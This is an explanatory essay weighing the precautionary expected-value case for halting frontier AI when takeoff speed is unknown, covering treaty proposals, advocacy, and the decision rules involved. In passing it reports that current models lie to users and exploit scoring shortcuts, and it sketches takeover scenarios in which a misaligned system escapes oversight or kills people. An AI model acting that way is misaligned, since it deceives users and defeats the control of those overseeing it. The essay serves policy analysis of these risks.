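# The precautionary expected-value argument for halting AI when takeoff speed is unknown

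## Calls to halt frontier AI and the question of takeoff speed

The precautionary expected-value argument for halting AI compares two possible mistakes. Governments could stop the development of more capable AI and later learn that it would have been safe, or they could let it continue and learn too late that it was not. Proponents think the second mistake would be so much worse that even someone who does not expect disaster should choose a halt. The argument is precautionary because it favors acting against a grave danger before anyone has proved it, and it uses expected value because it weights each possible outcome by its probability. "Frontier AI" refers to the most advanced general-purpose models being developed at a given time, at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

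### Superintelligence, misalignment and catastrophe

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across all domains, would probably come first. There is no agreed test for superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risk of extinction from AI. Its working definition covers any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That suits a treaty, but it makes danger part of the definition, whereas the broader definition leaves open the disputed question of whether a superintelligence would do harm.

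Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Companies build these systems with an automated training process that adjusts a model's weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, until the model performs well. The worry arises because nobody can set the model's goals by hand or tell from the weights how it will act in a situation unlike its training. Scher and colleagues point out that models already lie to users and exploit unintended shortcuts to a good score, despite their developers' efforts. This is decent evidence that training gives imperfect control over today's systems. Whether it predicts how a superintelligence would behave is much more contested, and Scher and colleagues offer intuitions on that point without claiming a full defence.

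An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. A misaligned superintelligence might kill people to stop them from building a rival system, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't include human survival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists loss of control alongside misuse by malicious people, war between great powers, and lasting dictatorship. Scher and his co-authors on the treaty think humanity would probably survive AI-driven unemployment, cyberattacks and even new biological weapons, but they single out loss of control because nobody could undo it. They note that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, which they consider far beyond the risk governments accept in, say, the nuclear industry.

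### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. A fast takeoff would take days to months, and a slow one would take many years. Takeoff could be fast if AI does AI research, because better AI would speed up the research, which would in turn produce better AI. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce substantially superhuman AI in "months or a few years", a range that covers quite different scenarios.

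In a fast takeoff, a company might finish a model in March that is as good at AI research as its best employees. It then runs a hundred thousand copies around the clock. By April the copies have found a way to train the next model with a tenth of the computing power, so the company trains it in a week on chips it already owns. The new model finds the next improvement even sooner. By June, before any legislature has held a hearing, the company has a system whose work nobody on its staff can follow or check.

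In a slow takeoff, the same model appears in the same March, but its copies soon run into bottlenecks that intelligence alone does little to relieve, such as experiments that occupy a data centre for months and chip factories that take years to build. Each year's model is somewhat better than the last. In the fourth year, a model causes a serious accident, governments react, and developers change their methods. Superintelligence arrives after fifteen years, by which time people have had some practice at managing the risks of AI.

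A halt works only if people order it in time, so the case for one depends on takeoff speed. If takeoff is slow, they can watch, learn and stop later, but if it is fast, the last good moment to stop probably comes while the model still looks like a very useful research assistant. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, and the argument for a halt starts from that disagreement.

### What a halt would consist of

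A halt is an enforced worldwide stop to the development of more capable frontier AI, lasting until stated conditions are met. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, written by Scher and colleagues, describes one in detail as a treaty with fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would try to bring in every other country.

Under Article I, each government would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, or seek to. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce one, each would also promise to prevent activities that "materially advance" toward it. The later articles turn this into things that inspectors can count. The main quantity is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which engineers measure in FLOP (floating-point operations):

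- Above 10²⁴ operations, members would ban training outright.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², anyone could train without permission.
- For models that already exist, members would ban further training runs above 10²³ operations.

The treaty's limits would push new training below a scale that developers had already passed, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. People could go on using existing models.

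A limit on training achieves little if developers can train in secret. Members would have 120 days to move every chip cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size needs roughly a week to perform 10²² operations, so a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ operations would take the largest unmonitored cluster about two years.

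The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. Forbidden or controlled topics would include better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. The restrictions are there largely because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues rely on. At that rate, it would take a little more than four years for a training run of 10²² operations to match what a run at the forbidden limit of 10²⁴ achieved at the start, and inspectors would not monitor a run that small. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven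 on its own, which equals nearly two years of ordinary improvement.

Article XV makes the agreement unlimited in duration, and its drafters expect that the halt might last decades. They do not set exact conditions for lifting it, but suggest a years-long record of success in alignment research, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They concede that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short, and they would prefer a treaty that governments can end early to one that expires too soon. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The draft permits sanctions against violators and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes, which are themselves dangerous.

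The drafters would rather restrict what a model can do than how much computation goes into it, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead. They set the limits well below any plausible danger point because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear, and because they judge that a limit set too high could be ruinous, while one set too low forgoes useful technology. Without that judgment about the stakes, uncertainty about the threshold would give no more reason to guess low than to guess high. The choice of 10²⁴ therefore applies the whole precautionary argument on a small scale, and its justification is only as strong as that argument.

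Scher and colleagues also argue, on more practical grounds, that banning training is no longer enough once a dangerous model exists. Governments would then have to monitor what people do with finished models, which is harder and more intrusive.

### Pauses and the off switch

A pause is a short stop, by one developer or many, that people expect to end within months or a few years. Its obvious weakness is that other developers keep going. The MIRI treaty's drafters estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of its governance research describes a more modest use for a pause. Governments might order one after an AI disaster, deal with the immediate danger, and use the time to arrange a lasting moratorium.

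Barnett and Scher use the term "off switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt frontier AI development if people later decide to, including the means to monitor AI projects and enforce restrictions on them. Building it would not commit anyone to a halt. They think even people who doubt the danger of misalignment should want it, since it would also help against terrorism and other threats to national security.

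Building an off switch first is the most natural alternative to an immediate halt. Governments could keep the benefits of further AI progress and still stop when danger becomes apparent. This works only if the danger becomes apparent early enough. MIRI estimates that the infrastructure could take years to build, and there may be no smaller disaster to serve as a warning. A fast takeoff could happen before the switch is ready, or before anyone sees a reason to use it.

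### Who is asking for what

As of late 2026, people who want limits on frontier AI want different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI ask for a worldwide stop. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in the passage that Scher and colleagues quote, warns of human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. The precautionary argument is for readers who find the book too confident. Readers who are convinced by the book have little use for that argument, and takeoff speed hardly affects their conclusion, because they expect present methods to lead to extinction at any speed.

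On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched a broader appeal, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

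The Statement's brevity probably made it easier to assemble such a wide coalition. It sets no computing limit, names no enforcer, and calls for prohibiting superintelligence without mentioning the increasingly capable models that would come before it. A signatory could therefore consistently want frontier development to continue for years. Getting from the Statement to something like MIRI's treaty requires the further premise that nobody can tell how close the next model will come to superintelligence.

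In November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, and they cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about the end of humanity (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), puts bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline, so the case does not depend on superintelligence.

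The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful include recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to improve AI systems) and building superintelligence. No court had ruled on the claims when the article appeared, a day after the filing. Even a complete victory would bind only these American companies, so developers in other countries could continue.

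In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, ask for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They do not propose a halt, and they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the AI companies to agree on those limits and to require safeguards before each step up. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

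In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that shares the essay's title, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a demanding enough safeguard requirement could stop a developer for a long time. The harder problem is that the plan needs developers to recognise a dangerous threshold before they cross it, and Scher and colleagues deny that anyone can do this reliably. Companies could set rough limits and correct them as they went if takeoff were slow, but they might have to get the limits right the first time if it were fast.

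The precautionary argument is that governments should halt AI now because an unneeded halt would only lose time, while failing to make a needed one could lead to human extinction. Nobody knows how fast AI will advance once it starts to improve itself, so governments that wait for proof of danger could act too late. This argument doesn't require the certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares or a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

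## The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Continuing to develop more capable AI may cause an AI catastrophe.
2. The chance of catastrophe is much higher if takeoff is fast, and nobody can tell beforehand whether it will be.
3. A halt would lower that chance.
4. An unneeded halt costs only delay, which is a recoverable loss, meaning one that people can make good later.
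5. Extinction is not recoverable.
6. Governments should choose whichever option has the higher expected value.

Proponents conclude that governments should halt AI now. As worded, the premises don't quite support that conclusion, because a halt could reduce the risk slightly yet cause losses that outweigh the reduction. People who accept all six premises can therefore still disagree about the quantities involved.

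### The danger and the speed

The first premise, that AI may cause a catastrophe, is hard to reject outright. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task, while most gave a lower figure. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at between 10% and 25%. These are opinions about an unprecedented event, not measurements. But the premise requires only that the chance not be negligible, and anyone who calls it negligible has to explain why so many people in the field disagree.

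In this argument, uncertainty about takeoff speed is the reason for governments to act now rather than wait for a clearer warning. The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Stop AI Now* that they can't count on getting one, and borrows Yoshua Bengio's image of racing into fog that may hide a cliff. Krueger grants that AI has improved quite steadily on some measures, but thinks the trend could break. Researchers might find far better learning algorithms, or AI agents might start gathering energy and other physical resources on their own and using them for further AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why a research ban that seems extreme*, on their book's website, that AI might be one breakthrough or five away from building smarter AI.

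This is a good case that nobody can rule out a fast takeoff. It doesn't show that one is likely, and an expected-value argument eventually needs an estimate of that probability.

### Whether a halt would lower the risk

Lukas Gloor complains in *AI pause can be the best course of action* (2024) that people argue too much about how high the risk is and too little about whether pausing would reduce it. Gloor puts the risk of ruin at 70%, but would favor a five-year pause even if the risk were 5%, as long as the pause lowered it to 4%. A critic can accept almost any estimate of the risk and still deny that a pause would lower it.

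Extra time makes AI safer only if somebody uses it to learn how to control AI, and nobody has measured how quickly that research reduces the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk at roughly 1% and to limit the delay to twelve months. Gan took many of the inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if developers go at full speed through an 18-month takeoff. Safety research would have to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous to keep the risk under the cap. At the baseline rate of progress, a developer that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months and reach the required level in about 17 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, but the regulator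 has only 30 (the 18 months of takeoff plus the year of delay).

In the same model, a developer can spend the start of the delay only on safety research and then resume its original course. If research is just productive enough for that plan to achieve both promised results, the total risk falls from 75% to 8%. A year's delay could therefore reduce risk a great deal or fairly little, depending on how productive safety research is, which everyone is guessing. Gan also points out that stopping the training of stronger models does not reduce the danger of running existing ones, which lasts as long as people use them.

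### Delay and extinction

Advocates of a halt weigh getting AI's benefits late against never getting them. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created superintelligence. But they call "now or never" a false dichotomy, since people who take the time to do the job properly can still have the benefits, while people who rush get "nothing, and worse than nothing". They generally approve of the risky experiments through which other technologies advanced. *Are you anti-technology?* argues that AI differs because its developers are gambling with the entire species, not just with themselves or their customers. Engineers are still alive after an air crash to work out what went wrong, but nobody would be left to do so after an AI disaster that killed everyone.

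The most disputed premise is that an unneeded halt would only delay AI's benefits, mostly because a halt could do other harm. People who die waiting for better medicine can't benefit when it arrives. Governments might also never lift the halt, or the halt itself might cause disasters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes that, under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

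Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the deaths by arguing that a misaligned superintelligence would kill the same people anyway. That is a fair answer if catastrophe is nearly certain, but it doesn't apply to an unneeded halt, where the superintelligence would have been safe and the patients might have lived. They also argue that medical research and narrow AI tools can continue without superintelligence, which would reduce the loss in either case but probably not remove it.

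Hardly anyone denies that extinction is permanent, but people disagree about how much it would destroy. According to *The standard case for delaying AI*, the usual argument seems to count only total well-being, as a utilitarian would, but rests on further ethical assumptions. For instance, a utilitarian might have to assume that the AI systems that replaced humanity would not be conscious in a way that matters morally. If they were conscious and happy, a strict utilitarian might still see value in a future without humans. Someone who thinks humanity's survival matters for its own sake, or that killing eight billion people is wrong whatever replaces them, can avoid this objection, but only by adding a moral premise to the six.

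### Expected value and a worked example

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Someone with a 1 in 10 chance of losing $500 has an expected loss of $50 and, if deciding by expected value, should pay up to $50 to remove the risk. Governments can use the same rule to compare a certain, modest loss with an unlikely but enormous one.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 1 and the delay from a halt as a loss of 0.01, so that the delay is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction. The chance of catastrophe, which here always means extinction, is 40% under fast takeoff and 1% under slow takeoff. A halt halves the risk in either case.

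| What people know about takeoff | Chance of catastrophe without a halt | Expected loss a halt averts | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will be slow | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Continue, by 0.005 |
| It will be fast | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.01 | Halt, by 0.19 |
| It has a 30% chance of being fast | 0.127 | 0.0635 | 0.01 | Halt, by 0.0535 |

The 0.127 in the bottom row is 0.3 × 0.4 plus 0.7 × 0.01. In that row, slow takeoff is more than twice as likely as fast takeoff, and continuing is right if takeoff is slow, but halting still has a much better expected value.

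This happens because the possible mistakes differ so much in size. Halting when takeoff turns out to be slow wastes 0.005, while continuing when it turns out to be fast wastes 0.19, which is 38 times as much. If *p* is the chance of fast takeoff, the choices come out even when

0.5 × (0.4*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)) = 0.01,

which gives a *p* of about 2.6%. Someone who is 95% sure that takeoff will be slow should still want a halt on these numbers.

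Uncertainty doesn't favor caution by itself. If the loss from delay were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the break-even chance of fast takeoff would rise to about 49%, so at 30% it would be better to continue. The calculation also doesn't strictly require takeoff speed. If the loss from delay is 0.01 and a halt averts half the risk, halting is worthwhile whenever the overall chance of catastrophe exceeds 2%.

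At a 30% chance of fast takeoff, the case for a halt has a fair amount of room for error. Halting is better than continuing as long as fast takeoff carries more than about a 4% chance of catastrophe. It would also be better if slow takeoff carried no risk. The margins are narrower for the loss from delay, which could rise to 0.0635, and for the share of the risk that a halt averts, which could fall from a half to about 8%. Smaller errors in both could together make continuing better, as they would if a halt averted only a quarter of the risk and the loss from delay were 0.04. The result therefore depends most on the claims that a halt works and that delay does little harm.

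A calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives some idea of how large a cost of 0.01 is. According to Jones, American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly economic output per head. By that measure, the example allows for a delay that costs Americans somewhat more than a year's output. The figure counts only people who are already alive, and Jones is concerned with spending on safety, not with a halt. A short pause might well cost less, and decades of delay could cost much more if superintelligence would have been safe. Gloor's hypothetical pause lowers the risk by one percentage point, so it would exactly break even at a cost of 0.01. Gloor's verdict that it would "clearly be good" therefore assumes that five years of delay cost less than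 that.

The example leaves out halt-induced risk, the chance that the halt itself causes a comparable disaster. It also leaves out the option for governments to continue for now and stop at the first signs of a fast takeoff.

Some advocates use a more cautious rule than expected value. The campaign group PauseAI concedes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that pausing too early would forgo some benefits of AI. It then credits the AI researcher Stuart Russell with the advice that anyone facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it were the shortest possible. This advice ignores how likely the short deadline is, so it would favor a halt even with only a 1% chance of fast takeoff, although continuing would have the higher expected value. The rule is closer to maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

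### Shapira's calculation

Liron Shapira, who defends the PauseAI movement, published a calculation with numerical estimates in *Pausing AI is positive expected value* (2024). It compares getting superintelligence by 2034 with delaying it until 2100. Shapira calls the delay a pause, though a 66-year stop is much closer to a halt. The calculation measures value in dollars and assigns zero to a future in which AI never surpasses human intelligence.

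| | Superintelligence by 2034 | Superintelligence in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it goes right | 50% | 70% |
| Value if it goes right | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ − 10²⁴ |
| Value if it goes wrong | −10¹⁸ | −10¹⁸ |
| Expected value | about 5 × 10²⁵ | about 7 × 10²⁵ |

The value of success, 10²⁶ dollars, is roughly the yearly output of a trillion present-day Earths. Shapira subtracts 10²⁴ dollars for the people who would die of cancer and old age, or suffer in other preventable ways, during the extra 66 years. The loss if AI goes wrong is a trillion future lives at a million dollars each. This is a hundred million times smaller than the value of success and makes no practical difference to the result, so the case against rushing depends on the chance of forfeiting the good future.

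Shapira assumes that delay reduces the value of success by 1%, much as in the illustrative example. On Shapira's other numbers, waiting until 2100 would be the better choice if it raised the chance of success from 50% to a little over 50.5%. Shapira assumes a gain of 20 percentage points, with little support beyond the idea that more time helps safety research catch up. But because a gain of little more than half a point would be enough, the argument depends much less on the size of the gain than on whether there is any gain at all and whether 1% is a fair estimate of the loss from delay. With the full 20-point gain, waiting would remain the better choice until the loss reached about 29% of the value of success. People who care mainly about those alive today might well put the loss higher, since most people alive today would be dead by 2100.

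A commenter objected that the calculation ignores the chance that civilization collapses for other reasons during the wait. Shapira doubted that this would change the answer. That seems right if the chance of permanent collapse is 0.1% a year, because the expected value of waiting falls only to about 6.5 × 10²⁵. At 0.5% a year, waiting has no advantage. Shapira's claim that no reasonable numbers would reverse the conclusion is therefore too strong, although reversing it would take fairly pessimistic numbers. Values as large as 10²⁶ also invite the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that they would let even a minute probability settle the matter, but the chance of failure here is 50%.

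Shapira describes the 2034 case as a fast takeoff, so the calculation doesn't involve uncertainty about speed. Shapira's later *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (2026) puts the chance of doom at 50% and the chance of "foom", slang for an extremely fast takeoff, at 10%. If both figures describe the same future, at least 40 of the 50 percentage points must come from slower routes to disaster. That would be hard to reconcile with the premise that speed makes most of the difference, but it wouldn't undermine the case for a halt. In the illustrative example, the halt still comes out ahead by 0.0145 when the chance of fast takeoff is 10%.

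### Opponents who grant the risk

Some people accept that AI could destroy humanity and still oppose any restraint on its development. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, replied to them in a 2026 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He argues that if there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down, these opponents are in effect saying that in those scenarios "our plan is to die". This is a strong reply to anyone who rules out restraint in all circumstances, but a weaker one to people who would stop later, on better evidence. Carlsmith especially wants governments to build the means to do that. People who think restraint would fail or backfire can also answer that slowing down wouldn't save anyone.

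Carlsmith offers a test for how long an ideally run slowdown should last. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Carlsmith uses 0.1% as a rough yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, further delay is worthwhile as long as each year lowers the risk from misalignment by more than about 0.1 percentage points, if the aim is to protect civilization as a whole, or about 1 percentage point, if the aim is to protect the people now alive. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, but perhaps not for decades.

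The same test counts against some advocates of a halt. Carlsmith criticizes those who would stop AI over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast research is reducing it, or who would continue a halt until they had something like a formal proof of safety. If the whole risk is 1%, a halt of any length can remove at most one percentage point. For people alive now, less than two years of ordinary deaths would outweigh that reduction.

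The sixth premise is about what governments should choose, as if they chose together, but in practice each government has to guess what the others will do. Carlsmith gives a hypothetical case in which the chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country does better to race if its rival is racing, but if its rival is holding back, racing would add 40 percentage points to its own risk of extinction, and it probably wouldn't gain enough to justify that. So each country could have selfish reasons to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. This makes a joint halt look more feasible than the usual talk of an arms race suggests, but it requires both governments to believe in the danger, because one that saw little risk would race whatever its rival did.

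### Advocates who expect catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares don't need this argument, but they allow that they could be wrong. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the title of their book does not express "complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, but nobody would think the warning mistaken for that reason. They still consider it "overwhelmingly more likely" that superintelligence would kill everyone.

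*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* also rejects the language of precaution. It says that the danger is not a "tail risk" (an unlikely extreme) and that the call to stop is not made "out of an abundance of caution". It compares AI to a car heading for a cliff, not to one with faulty seatbelts. It does not demand a mathematical proof of safety before anyone proceeds. It holds that no such proof could guarantee how a real machine behaves, and it approves of society taking justified risks.

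If the chance of catastrophe were 95% at any takeoff speed, a figure chosen only to represent near certainty, a halt that averted half the risk would be worth 0.475 in the illustrative example. Delay would have to be almost half as bad as extinction before continuing made sense. Evidence that the harm from delay is several times greater than 0.01 could therefore defeat the precautionary argument while barely weakening Yudkowsky and Soares's case. To answer them, a critic has to show that superintelligence built with present methods has a good chance of being safe.

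## Precautionary principles and expected value compared

An expected-value argument requires at least a rough probability of catastrophe, and many people who want a halt doubt that anyone can supply one. They can appeal instead to precaution, since some versions of it require no probabilities. The two kinds of reasoning often support the same choice, but PauseAI's rule of assuming the shortest possible deadline would support a halt even when expected value did not.

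The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no precise probabilities, and under ignorance they can't even list the outcomes. Advanced AI probably lies between risk and uncertainty, since people have rough probability estimates that they don't much trust.

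An expected-value calculation can sometimes settle the decision with only a rough range of probabilities. In the worked example, a halt is worthwhile whenever the overall chance of catastrophe exceeds 2%, so someone who is sure only that it lies between 5% and 90% can favor a halt without choosing a number. A precautionary principle changes the decision only if credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. With AI they probably do, partly because that point depends on how much would be lost by delaying, and people disagree widely about that.

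### Weak and strong principles

At a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. This is called the weak precautionary principle. Applying it requires no probabilities, and it is a reply to people who would wait for proof that AI is dangerous. But it doesn't specify what governments should do. They could comply by requiring safety tests while development continues, and anyone who wanted a halt would still have to show that it was cost-effective.

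In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and called for the people who propose a hazardous activity to bear the burden of proving it safe. Under this strong version of the precautionary principle, AI development would stop until developers met that burden. Barnett and Scher set a similar condition for lifting a halt, requiring "justified confidence" that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe.

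How long such a halt would last depends on the standard of proof. Defenders of the strong principle usually want proof up to some threshold, which is more reasonable than demanding certainty, but a threshold such as "less than a 1% chance of catastrophe" reintroduces probabilities. Defenders also point out that developers have a reason not to look for dangers if they may proceed until somebody else proves harm, and that requiring approval gives them a reason to look. This is a good argument for licensing finished products but a weaker one for a halt, because developers would have to show that a model is safe without being allowed to build it.

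The German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Someone who applies it to takeoff speed plans for a fast takeoff even if a slow one looks likelier. The heuristic requires no probabilities, only forecasts that are credible enough to compare. Critics object that people who discount good news will end up with distorted beliefs. A common reply is that what regulators assume can differ from what scientists believe. For example, toxicologists often set a limit for people by dividing the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100, without believing that people are exactly 100 times as sensitive. The low computing limits that Scher and colleagues propose have the same justification.

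A more serious problem with Jonas's rule is that it also applies to forecasts about the halt. If a credible pessimist expects governments to go to war over enforcement, that forecast gets extra weight under the rule too, and the rule alone doesn't determine which forecast should take priority.

### Maximin and regret

Maximin, which considers only the worst outcome of each option, requires a ranking of outcomes but no probabilities. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose the second option if they had no idea of the odds. If they knew that the chance of a bullet was one in ten million, some would reasonably choose the first.

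Gardiner therefore limits the rule to certain conditions, mostly borrowed from John Rawls. It applies only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, find the worst outcome of the other option unacceptable, and consider that outcome realistic. *There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim that this restricted rule matches our intuitions about the central cases, and denies that any single formula could capture precaution.

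Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and there is a decent case that extinction through AI is realistic. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that people can estimate the risk of an unprecedented event from its parts. AI systems already outperform people in many narrow fields and sometimes behave in ways their makers did not want. Humans, as the most capable species so far, have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. None of this closely resembles an AI takeover, but it is probably enough to meet the requirement that a threat be realistic. Hopster finds that scholars on all sides of the debate accept this requirement. But if Tokson is right that such estimates are possible, it is harder to maintain that no reliable probabilities exist.

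It is much less clear that people care little about what they would give up by halting AI. Even Yudkowsky, Soares and Shapira, who want to stop or delay superintelligence, think its benefits could be enormous. Advocates can answer that a halt only postpones those gains, but then they rely on the disputed premise that little is lost by delaying. Maximin is also somewhat trivial under Gardiner's conditions, because nobody needs a special rule to give up what they hardly want in order to avoid a disaster.

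Even if all the conditions held, maximin might not favor a halt, because a halt doesn't guarantee survival. Here are the possible losses on the scale of the worked example, where extinction counts as 1 and delay as 0.01:

| | A halt would prevent the catastrophe | AI would be safe anyway | The catastrophe would happen despite a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Continue | 1 | 0 | 1 |

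The worst outcome of halting is delay followed by extinction, which is slightly worse here than extinction alone, so maximin favors continuing. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson reached a similar result with the example of a dying lake. A chemical might save the lake, but it would harm animals and might not work. Hansson concluded that the cautious choice was to leave the lake alone, since the worst case of treating it was a dead lake and harmed animals. With AI, one could reply that a delay would give people some extra years before the catastrophe, so maximin would favor halting. Either way, the decision would depend on a tiny difference between two disasters, regardless of how likely a halt is to work.

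Tokson's use of maximin has the same problem. Tokson relies on it to defend early regulation such as SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required basic safety measures from frontier developers. Such a law might make extinction less likely, but extinction would still be the worst possible outcome. Maximin ignores probability, so it gives no weight to the benefit Tokson has in mind.

Minimax regret suits the case for a halt better. Regret is the gap between the outcome people get and the best one they could have had in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the table, the largest regret is 0.01 from halting and 0.99 from continuing, so people following the rule would halt. This rule is the nearest formal equivalent of the claim that an unneeded halt loses only time. It also needs no probabilities, though it does need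 a numerical measure of how bad each outcome is.

The philosopher Catriona McKinnon makes much the same comparison for climate change. If precautions turn out to be unnecessary, people will have wasted money, but if they were necessary and nobody took them, later generations may struggle to survive. McKinnon argues for precaution as a matter of justice toward whoever would be worst off, in any generation. This argument also applies to AI as long as the worst result of an unnecessary halt is waste.

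### Repeated exposure to ruin

A different argument for precaution is based on what happens when people repeat a gamble many times. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, treat some public dangers as problems of "ruin", in which a whole system could fail. They would allow an action suspected of causing such harm only if scientists were nearly certain it was safe.

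Suppose each bet gives a gambler a 99% chance of doubling her money and a 1% chance of losing everything. Each bet multiplies her expected wealth by 1.98, so if she decides by expected value, she keeps betting everything she has. Her chance of still having any money after *n* bets is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after 100 bets and less than 1% after 500. Her expected wealth keeps growing only because her winnings are astronomical in the tiny fraction of cases where she never loses. Most people would sensibly stop betting to avoid ruin, even though stopping lowers their expected wealth.

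If each new generation of frontier models carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, twenty generations would carry about an 18% chance. That is a good reason not to approve each model merely because its own risk looks small. But the total depends on the risk persisting. If the risk started at 1% and halved with each generation, the total would never exceed 2%. And if the first superintelligence either destroys humanity or makes it safe, humanity faces the greatest risk only once.

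A halt also leaves people exposed to other dangers. Carlsmith's rough figure of 0.1% a year for existential catastrophes unrelated to AI comes to nearly 10% over a century. If a safe superintelligence would end those dangers, the ruin argument counts against a very long halt. That argument doesn't require exact probabilities, but it requires some reason to think the danger will persist.

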